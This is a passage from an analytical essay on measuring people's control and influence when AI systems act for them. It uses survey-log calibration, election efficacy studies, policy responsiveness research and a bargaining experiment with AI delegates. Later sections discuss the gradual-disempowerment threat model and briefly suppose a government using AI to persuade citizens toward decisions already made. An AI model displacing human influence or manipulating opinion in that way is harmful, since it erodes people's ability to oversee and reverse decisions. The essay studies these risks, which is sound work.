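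People may also do more of the work than a transcript shows. If the teacher asks Claude for a worksheet and rewrites half of it in a word processor, the log contains only her instruction and Claude's original worksheet. In each of these cases, her answer would be right, but the log would be incomplete or describe someone else.

The remaining two explanations are that people may describe the way they work inaccurately, or may perceive more collaboration than there is. Anonymity or careful wording would do little to correct a mistaken perception, because the error is in what people feel rather than in how they report it. There is some reason to suspect inaccurate description, because 69% of the professionals mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work, and one fact-checker tells no colleagues about using it. A person with that worry might prefer to say that AI helps them than that it does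 the work.

Anthropic's categories may add to the gap. It counts a conversation as automated if the user gives an order and gets a result, but also if the user asks for an edit and then for changes, such as a more casual tone. Someone who asks for eight rounds of changes might well call this collaboration, and may have considerable influence over the final text.

All 125 creative professionals interviewed wanted to stay in charge of what they made, but when discussing particular pieces, some admitted they had little control. One artist put the split at 60% AI and 40% their own ideas, and a musician reluctantly conceded that a software plugin had "most of the control." These remarks suggest that interviewees can notice a loss of control when they consider a specific piece of work, though nobody has checked the artist's figures.

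### Linking answers to the same person's sessions

The interviews can't show which explanation is right, because Anthropic did not compare the interviewees' answers with their conversations. Anthropic did link people's answers to their sessions in a separate survey launched in April 2026. It sampled up to 20 sessions per respondent from mid-May to early June and excluded anyone with fewer than five. This left about 9,700 people with both survey answers and an automation share, the share of their sessions in which Claude did the task with little or no input from them.

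The survey asked how people expected AI to affect six aspects of their work over the next year: pay, job security, the ability to find a new job, meaning, autonomy and contact with other people. People with a higher automation share were more likely to expect a positive effect on each, and the difference was largest for pay and finding a new job. They were also more likely to say that AI was making their skills more valuable, but about as likely as everyone else to say they were learning more.

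The survey supports neither the worry that heavy users mistake convenience for control nor the more optimistic view that experienced users know they have gained autonomy, mainly because people were giving expectations. A person who predicted in April that AI would improve their autonomy did not report how much autonomy they had then, and nobody could know at the time whether the prediction was right. Anthropic could check the predictions about pay and job security by asking the same people a year later what had happened, but checking the predictions about autonomy would require an outside measure.

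People also chose how to use Claude, and those who were already optimistic about AI may have handed over more tasks for that reason. The result hardly changed when Anthropic accounted for how long people had used Claude, a rough sign of enthusiasm. But people who signed up on the same day can differ greatly in enthusiasm. Another possibility is that people who automate more benefit more, which would justify their optimism.

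The automation share is an uncertain measure of each person's habits. For someone who automates half of their sessions, a random sample of 20 sessions would typically be off by about 11 percentage points, and a sample of five by about 22. The share also covers only their use of Claude. A high share does not necessarily mean low influence, because one exact instruction can determine the result.

Linking removed the mismatch between two groups of people, but the linked sample does not represent workers in general. About 30% of those who answered worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees. Women made up 12% of the linked sample, and their automation share was 7.3 percentage points lower than that of men in similar occupations. A population survey with as many women as men would probably have a lower average automation share for that reason alone.

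### How a calibration study would work

A calibration study would measure how far people's reports of control differ from their actual influence, and why. It would need reports and outside measures from the same people, as in Anthropic's linked survey, but also for the same period and domain. A researcher interested in grocery shopping could ask participants at the end of each month how much control they had over the groceries they received, and then examine that month's orders from every device and shop. This wouldn't work for a question about control over life as a whole, because no log covers all of that.

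The researcher would also need a measure of influence, which ordinary logs rarely provide. Suppose Rosa, who lets an agent order her groceries, agrees to ask for oat milk on ten days and ordinary milk on ten others, all picked at random by the researcher. Oat milk arrives on nine of the ten days when she asks for it and on three of the ten when she doesn't, so her estimated influence is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. With so few days, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.9. Averaged over several hundred participants, the estimate would be precise enough to show how people's answers relate to their influence.

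Asking people the same questions repeatedly separates their answering habits from changes in their circumstances. If Rosa gives high numbers to everything every month, her habit cancels out when the researcher compares one month's answer with the next. A few vignettes in each round would show whether her standards had shifted.

The last step is to model the gap. Parry and colleagues recommend this for screen time, because errors there seem to follow patterns. Some studies found that accuracy depended on how much people used media, and one found that it depended on their well-being. A simple model for control would be

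reported control = a + b × influence + c × success

where success is the share of orders that turn out as the person wants, a is the person's own habit with the scale, and b and c show how strongly the answer follows influence and success. If c is close to zero, the answer follows influence and can stand in for it. If c is large, people are partly reporting how well things went.

Suppose that for Rosa, a = 0, b = 3 and c = 6. In January, her influence is 0.8 and 70% of her orders turn out as she wants, so she answers 3 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.7 = 6.6. By June, she has a new agent that mostly ignores her requests, so her influence is 0.4. But its standard basket suits her taste, and 90% of her orders turn out as she wants. She answers 3 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.9 = 6.6 again, even though her influence has halved.

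A researcher can estimate b and c separately only if influence and success sometimes change independently. In everyday use they may rise together, because a good agent both follows requests and gets results. The researcher could therefore randomly assign consenting people to an agent that follows their requests or one that relies on a well-chosen standard basket. Doing this with everyone who answers a national survey would be too expensive, but a few hundred people could take part in the calibration study, and the model fitted to their data could then help interpret the answers of thousands.

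### How a survey can miss a doubling

Governments and researchers may want to know how many people have lost control, rather than exactly how much influence each person has. They could use a survey to flag everyone whose answer falls below a cut-off. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people have lost control over some part of their lives, and that the survey flags 30% of them and 15% of the other 800. It would flag 60 people who have lost control and 120 who have not. Those 180 people would give an estimate of 18%, compared with the true figure of 20%.

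Of 1,000 people, 200 have lost control and the survey flags 180. The totals are close because two errors nearly cancel out. The survey misses 140 of the people who have lost control and wrongly flags 120 who have not. If the number who have lost control doubles to 400 and the error rates stay the same, the survey flags 120 of them and 90 of the other 600. The share of people flagged then rises from 18% to 21%, while the share who have lost control rises from 20% to 40%.

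| People who have lost control | Flagged correctly | Flagged by mistake | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 1,000 | 0 | 150 | 15% |
| 200 of 1,000 | 60 | 120 | 18% |
| 400 of 1,000 | 120 | 90 | 21% |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 300 | 0 | 30% |

When actual losses rise by 20 percentage points, reported losses rise by only three. Any change in reported losses is 15% of the actual change because the two flagging rates differ by 0.15 (0.30 − 0.15). Larroulet Philippi obtained the same quantity from sensitivity plus specificity minus one. In a survey of 1,000 people, random variation alone could easily produce or hide a three-point change.

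A calibration study can help, because it supplies the two flagging rates. With both rates, a researcher can work back to the true share:

share who have lost control = (share flagged − 0.15) ÷ 0.15

For a flagged share of 18%, this gives an estimated 20% who have lost control, and for 21% it gives 40%. But dividing by 0.15 multiplies every error by almost seven. With 1,000 respondents, a flagged share of 18% is uncertain by about 2.4 percentage points either way, so the estimated share who have lost control is uncertain by about 16 points and could be anywhere from 4% to 36%. With 10,000 respondents, the range narrows to about 15% to 25%.

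The correction also assumes that the survey's error rates stay the same. Suppose losses double to 400, but pleasant and reliable assistants make everyone else more confident, so the survey wrongly flags only 10% of them instead of 15%. It then flags 120 people who have lost control and 60 who have not. The total is still 18%, so the old correction would again give an estimate of 20%. The drop in mistaken flags, though an improvement in itself, would hide 200 new losses. A single calibration study would therefore soon be out of date, and researchers would have to repeat it with new participants as the systems change.

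### Who would agree, and who holds the logs

Such a study would collect a lot of personal information. Conversations with an assistant can include symptoms, debts and quarrels, and the study would link them to survey answers about a person's job, age and opinions. Many people would refuse to take part. In Junco's study, only 17% of the students he invited completed the first survey, and fewer than half of those agreed to install the tracking software, so the records covered fewer than 9% of those invited. If the people who refuse are also the ones who feel least in control of their data, a calibration model would fit people who feel in control better than people who don't.

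Researchers could reduce the risk by not collecting the conversations. Software on a participant's device could count how often the result changed when the request changed, and send only the totals. But the software would have to interpret the requests, and researchers who never saw them could not check whether it had interpreted them correctly.

The companies that make AI systems hold the logs, and they have an interest in showing that their users are in control. Anthropic released its interview transcripts, with participants' consent, so outsiders can read what people said. For the linked survey, though, outsiders can't recalculate anyone's automation share, and Anthropic decided which kinds of session count as automated. Not all of its published results are flattering, since they include the gap between interviews and logs. Each company's logs would also understate how much people delegate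 if they use several assistants. Independent researchers could ask users to donate their sessions, as the developers in the *SWE-chat* collection did.

A log can't show whether a person endorses what happened. One of the TikTok participants opened the app "to let myself be carried along" and thought that having to tap for every video would be frustrating. Another person could watch the same feed for the same number of minutes and feel trapped. Their logs might be identical, and only they could explain the difference. If researchers in a calibration study treated the log as correct and changed the first person's answer to match it, they would replace a true report with a false one.

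It helps to ask about influence and endorsement separately. Researchers can use an experiment like Rosa's to check people's answers to "If you had wanted something else, would the result have been different?" They should record answers to "Were you content to leave this to the agent?" without correcting them, because only the person can answer that question.

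## From personal control to a society's influence over its institutions

Rosa's experiment would show how far her own requests change the groceries she receives, but not whether all the shoppers who use her agent could together get a supplier to sell something new. Surveys have the same limit, because they ask each person about their own control and then average the answers. Much of the worry about AI and human influence concerns what whole populations can change.

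In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over economies, cultures and states without any AI system seizing power. People now influence these systems partly on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP. If AI systems came to do most of the work, companies and governments would depend less on people and have less reason to give them what they want.

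Workers whose employers need them have some influence even if they never strike, so they may not notice losing it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild version of this outcome, in which people stay wealthy while their share of economic decisions shrinks, and economic growth hides the loss. These people might have better goods and more choice every year, and could truthfully report more control over their lives.

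*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, noting that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But personal and collective influence can differ whether or not that assumption is right.

### One voter and a hundred shoppers

Suppose a town votes on whether an AI system should assign school places, and the proposal wins 5,200 to 4,800. Dilan voted for it. If he had wanted the opposite, it would still have won, 5,199 to 4,801, so he had no influence over the result, and neither did any other individual voter. But if 300 of the supporters had wanted the opposite, the proposal would have lost 4,900 to 5,100.

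If a survey asked all 10,000 voters how much their own wishes had affected the decision, each could truthfully answer "not at all", even though they made the decision together. Dilan would be right that "people like me" had no say if he meant only himself, but not if he meant the few hundred parents who share his views.

The influence formula also works for a group:

group influence = P(outcome | everyone in the group wants it) − P(outcome | nobody in the group wants it)

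For the town's voters this is 1 − 0 = 1, while the average of their individual influences is 0.

The opposite can happen too. Suppose the assistants of a hundred households choose between five electricity tariffs from the same supplier. Each household gets whichever tariff it asks for, so each has an influence of 1 over that choice. All the households would prefer a tariff without a fixed monthly charge, which the supplier does not offer. When households bought 70% of the supplier's power, they could have threatened to leave together, and the supplier would have had to take the threat seriously. Now a data centre buys 95% of the power, and the supplier could do without the households.

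These households might rate their control over their electricity contracts 9 out of 10 in both periods. They would be right about their choice among the five tariffs, but the ratings would not show that they had lost their influence over which tariffs exist. The daily chatbot users Beacock and colleagues interviewed may have noticed a similar difference, since most felt better able to get things done but fewer felt better able to deal with institutions or shape them.

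### How an election changes the answers

Elections are a useful test of survey questions about control because they decide on a known date who governs, while each person still has one vote. In *National Elections and Political Attitudes*, Clarke and Acock (1989) used interviews with 2,257 Americans before the 1984 elections and 969 afterwards, and found that people who had supported winning candidates came to feel more politically effective.

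The winners may have been right. If "people like me" means the supporters of a party, they have more say once that party governs. This explanation fits the US election of 1996 less well, because the presidency and Congress stayed in the same hands. Banducci and Karp (2003) report in *How Elections Change the Way Citizens View the Political System* that the share of Americans who thought they had no say still fell by 15 per cent between the last interviews before the election and those after it. Of the people interviewed both times, 32 per cent gave a more favourable answer the second time and 24 per cent a less favourable one, so more than half changed their answer within a few months. Some of these changes are probably random, but Banducci and Karp also link changes in attitudes to whether people's party had won, how closely they followed the news and how they saw the economy.

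Later research suggests that the effect of winning fades. *Clarifying the “People Like Me”* (2022) cites Davis and Hitt, who found only a short-term boost among the winner's voters and a decline among the loser's voters. The effect is not universal either. In Britain, supporters of the winning party traditionally felt better able to change the country, but McKay (2018), in *Losers don’t lose hope*, reports that opposition supporters had become more likely to feel this way.

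Election results affect how much control people feel they have over their own lives. *Trajectories of Psychological Outcomes During the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (Stavrova et al., 2026) surveyed 623 Americans up to seven times, from three weeks before the vote to 16 weeks after it. Participants rated statements such as "I have little control over the things that happen to me". Before the election, future Trump voters reported barely more control than other voters (a correlation of 0.08). The correlation was 0.30 in a survey that opened four hours after the result was clear, and still 0.18 at 16 weeks after the vote.

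People's jobs, savings and families can hardly have changed in the hours after the announcement. Those who had voted for a losing candidate may have expected policies that would restrict them, which would make their lower ratings a reasonable forecast. But the question was about the present, and answers to a similar question in a survey about AI would reflect the same kinds of hopes and fears. The sample average also obscured the difference between the two groups of voters. It fell by about 0.09 standard deviations when the result came in and was back at its starting point by the last survey, because ratings had ended a little higher among the winner's voters and a little lower among the losers' voters.

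Answers to the World Values Survey's question about choice and control have long predicted life satisfaction. People who report more control tend to be more satisfied, which could be because feeling in control makes life better or because contented people feel more in control. As with job control and health, the link could hold even if people were wrong about how much control they had, so it is weak evidence of what a population can change.

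People also report high levels of control when the questions are broad. In a poll of 2,009 US adults for the Archbridge Institute in September 2025, 90% agreed that they had agency over their lives, and 84% agreed that they had agency over their finances. In Pew's survey three months earlier, most adults reported little or no control over AI's part in their lives. Both findings can be true, because a person can change jobs, give up drinking or move closer to family without having any say in how banks and employers use AI.

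### Policy and the feeling of having a say

Political scientists have two main ways to check whether citizens influence policy. Congruence is how close policy is to what citizens want, and responsiveness is how much policy changes when their wishes change. Responsiveness is closer to influence, because policy can match citizens' wishes by chance or because someone more powerful wants the same thing. Matsusaka (2026) describes an unresolved tension in how researchers measure representation.

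That possibility is central to a dispute about the United States. Martin Gilens compared how strongly different income groups supported policy proposals with whether the government adopted them in the following years. Policy followed the preferences of people near the top of the income range more closely than those of people in the middle. In 2014, Gilens and Benjamin Page argued that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect once they accounted for the wishes of affluent people and organised interest groups. Critics replied that affluent and average Americans agree on most issues, so average citizens often get what they want anyway.

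Both sides could be describing the same government. Suppose affluent and average citizens agree on 80 of 100 proposals, and the government always does what the affluent want. Average citizens then get their way on 80% of the proposals but have no influence over any of them. Only the 20 proposals on which the two groups disagree could reveal that lack of influence.

The evidence is mixed. Rosset (2022), in *Perceptions of (Unequal) Responsiveness and their Consequences for Electoral Participation*, reports that most studies of this kind, in several countries, have found a bias towards richer citizens, but cites two that found no clear link between economic status and influence. In *Popular Control of Public Policy*, Matsusaka compared American states' laws with public opinion on ten prominent issues. State law matched the majority's preference 59% of the time, nine percentage points more often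 than random policies would have. If majorities were for a policy as often as against it, that would correspond to an influence of 0.59 − 0.41 = 0.18. This could be too high if some states chose the popular policy for reasons other than public opinion.

People's own assessments partly agree with the finding of bias. In Rosset's survey of western Europeans and Americans in 2019, most people in every income group thought the rich had more influence over policy, and views differed little with income. Perhaps rich and poor had both noticed a real bias, or perhaps they shared a general suspicion of politics. Rosset asked about the political system as a whole and avoided the phrase "people like me", so similar answers do not mean that rich and poor felt equally influential.

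Among people with low and middle incomes, those who believed that the rich had more influence were less likely to vote. If this belief stops them from voting, politicians have less reason to listen to them, much as Marta's shifts stopped matching her wishes once she stopped asking.

### Asking about everyone, answering about oneself

Researchers might try to measure collective influence by asking people about it. The European Social Survey asks people whether their government "changes policies in response to what most people think". *Perceptions of policy responsiveness* (Hillen, Steiner and Landwehr, 2024) compared the answers of almost 50,000 people in 28 democracies with outside estimates of where 51 governments stood on several political scales. It then calculated how far each government was from the respondent's own position and from that of the median citizen, who has as many people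 on one side as on the other.

People rated a government as more responsive to most people if its position was close to their own. This held on the general left-right scale and on redistribution, European integration and social questions. Closeness to the median citizen, which the question was supposed to be about, made a clear difference only on the left-right scale. Even there, people rated a government lower for being far from the median only when it was also far from their own position.

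One explanation is that people overestimate how many others share their opinions, so a government that agrees with them seems to agree with the majority. Another is that they answer an easier question about themselves in place of the hard one. In a Swedish experiment that Hillen and colleagues describe, Esaiasson and colleagues varied fictional decisions about immigration. People thought politicians were more responsive when a decision matched their own wishes and also when it matched what they believed the majority wanted, but their own wishes strongly influenced their beliefs about the majority. An average of such answers may therefore show how many people agree with the government, even though the question is about everyone.

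Other studies disagree about what the standard efficacy questions measure. Wolak (2017), in *Feelings of Political Efficacy in the Fifty States*, argues that people feel more influential when their state gives them a voice and delivers the policies they want, which would make their answers at least partly a response to government. But Chamberlain found no link between external efficacy and people's trust in government or approval of the president and Congress. *Clarifying the "People Like Me"* suggests that the usual questions measure satisfaction with politics, though Chamberlain's result doesn't fit that suggestion well either. Clarke and Acock's tests grouped the statement about "people like me" with internal efficacy, a person's confidence in their own ability to take part in politics, rather than with external efficacy.

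An OECD paper, *Testing the evidence*, is more favourable, reporting good evidence that measures of external efficacy are accurate. Accurate here means that the answers are consistent over time and reflect the underlying concept. Since that concept is a belief about government, a question can meet both criteria and still provide little evidence of whether the belief is true. In King and colleagues' survey, the order of China and Mexico reversed after correction with vignettes, which is a reason for caution about comparing raw answers between countries.

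Questions about political influence may be more useful when they name the group. *Clarifying the "People Like Me"* used answers from white, Black, Latino and Asian Americans about how much influence their own racial group had in politics. These answers predicted who took part in politics more consistently than the standard questions. This shows that people act on beliefs about their group's influence, but not that those beliefs are accurate.

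### Keeping control in a group of three

Measuring individuals' control can also mislead because one person's choices change what others can achieve. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play a bargaining game in 81 groups of three. Each player had coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players, and nobody knew the others' values. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap, and the other two privately accepted or declined. Everyone could gain if the chips went to the players who valued them most.

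Each group played three games, each with a different kind of AI help, in random order. The Advisor recommended a move, which the player could change. The Coach commented on a move the player had already planned. The Delegate made the move itself, and the player could see its reasons but not stop it. All three ran on the same AI model, and players could ignore the help on any turn. The researchers compared the results with those of 72 groups from an earlier study, who had played without AI and achieved 53.7% of the largest possible gain.

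| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it for another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Group's share of the possible gain, compared with no AI | +0.6 points | +2.6 points | +8.4 points |
| Joint gain per accepted trade, AI-assisted offers | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Joint gain per accepted trade, players' own offers | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

The remaining 21% of players wanted no AI at all. One player who preferred the Advisor said, "I also like that I still have full control." Players changed about 29% of the offers the Advisor recommended, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only about 31% changed their offer after hearing from the Coach.

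Groups did best with the Delegate, which gave each player the least say over individual moves, but the evidence for this is only suggestive. The gain was statistically significant by itself, but not after correcting for three comparisons (p = 0.10). The players without AI had also taken part in a different study. The AI took about ten seconds to answer, and players had a minute per turn, so they had less time to review its advice.

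Players who kept making their own offers also did better when the Delegate was available to the group. On average, they each achieved 21.8% of the possible gain, compared with 17.9% for players in the earlier study. One person's decision to delegate may have improved the trades on offer to everyone, but these players had chosen not to delegate and may have been better at the game. With the Advisor, players who made all their own offers did no better than those in the earlier study.

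Zhu and colleagues did not ask players to rate their control. If players had rated their control highest with the Advisor, a manager choosing a tool by those ratings would have picked one that hardly improved the group's results. For this reason, the researchers recommend that designers look at group results as well as individual preferences.

Even so, a higher gain is evidence of success rather than influence, because the players, like Wen's students, all had the same goal. To measure the group's influence, the researchers would have to change the chips' assigned values and check whether the trades changed to match. Players may also have wanted control for reasons the game did not reward. For example, small, equal swaps can build trust between people who will deal with each other again, but these players met for only one session.

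### What an indicator of collective influence would need

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics, none of which is a survey of how much control people feel. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions made by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring how much popular content people still create, and for politics, how complex laws have become, what part AI plays in making policy, and how well democratic procedures still affect outcomes. They admit that many of these systems have no outside standard to check against.

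Some of these indicators have the same weakness as counts of human decisions in coding sessions. An AI system that makes 80% of a company's major decisions may be doing exactly what the owners want, and the owners may or may not be doing what anyone else wants. Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to distinguish AI that strengthens people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. Labour's share of GDP is a better measure of how much companies depend on people. If it fell from 60% to 20%, a general strike would threaten much less of the economy, even if nobody yet had a reason to strike.

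To measure influence itself, a researcher would have to choose a group and a kind of decision, record what the group wants, and check whether outcomes change when its wishes change. Suppose pollsters ask residents of 80 cities whether an AI system should decide on housing benefits. Most residents want this in 40 cities, and 24 of those cities introduce it. Most residents oppose it in the other 40, and 16 introduce it. The estimated influence of local majorities is 24/40 − 16/40 = 0.2. With so few cities, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.4. Estimates for national governments would be even less certain, because they make far fewer comparable decisions.

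The estimate would be too high if companies that sell such systems lobbied hardest in cities where residents already liked the systems. The researcher would therefore have to find out what the companies wanted and look closely at cities where the companies and residents disagreed. In my example of affluent and average citizens, four fifths of the proposals could not have shown whose wishes counted.

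Pollsters would also have to ask people what they want before a policy is introduced. Citizens notice policy changes and adjust what they want, according to research that Rosset cites. A government could use AI to persuade people to like what it had already decided, much as the steering assistant did with the sea. Repeated polls could show whether opinion or policy changed first, though a government that anticipated a shift in opinion might act before the shift appeared in the polls.

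It is harder to find out whether a population could reverse a decision it currently likes, because it has no reason to try. Kulveit and colleagues fear a loss of influence that is effectively irreversible. Residents who are happy with their city's automated benefits system could keep reporting high control for years after the last official who knew how to process a claim had retired. Each year, the city could have staff process a random sample of claims without the system. This would show whether the city could still manage without the system if residents voted to switch it off, but not whether the government would obey the vote.
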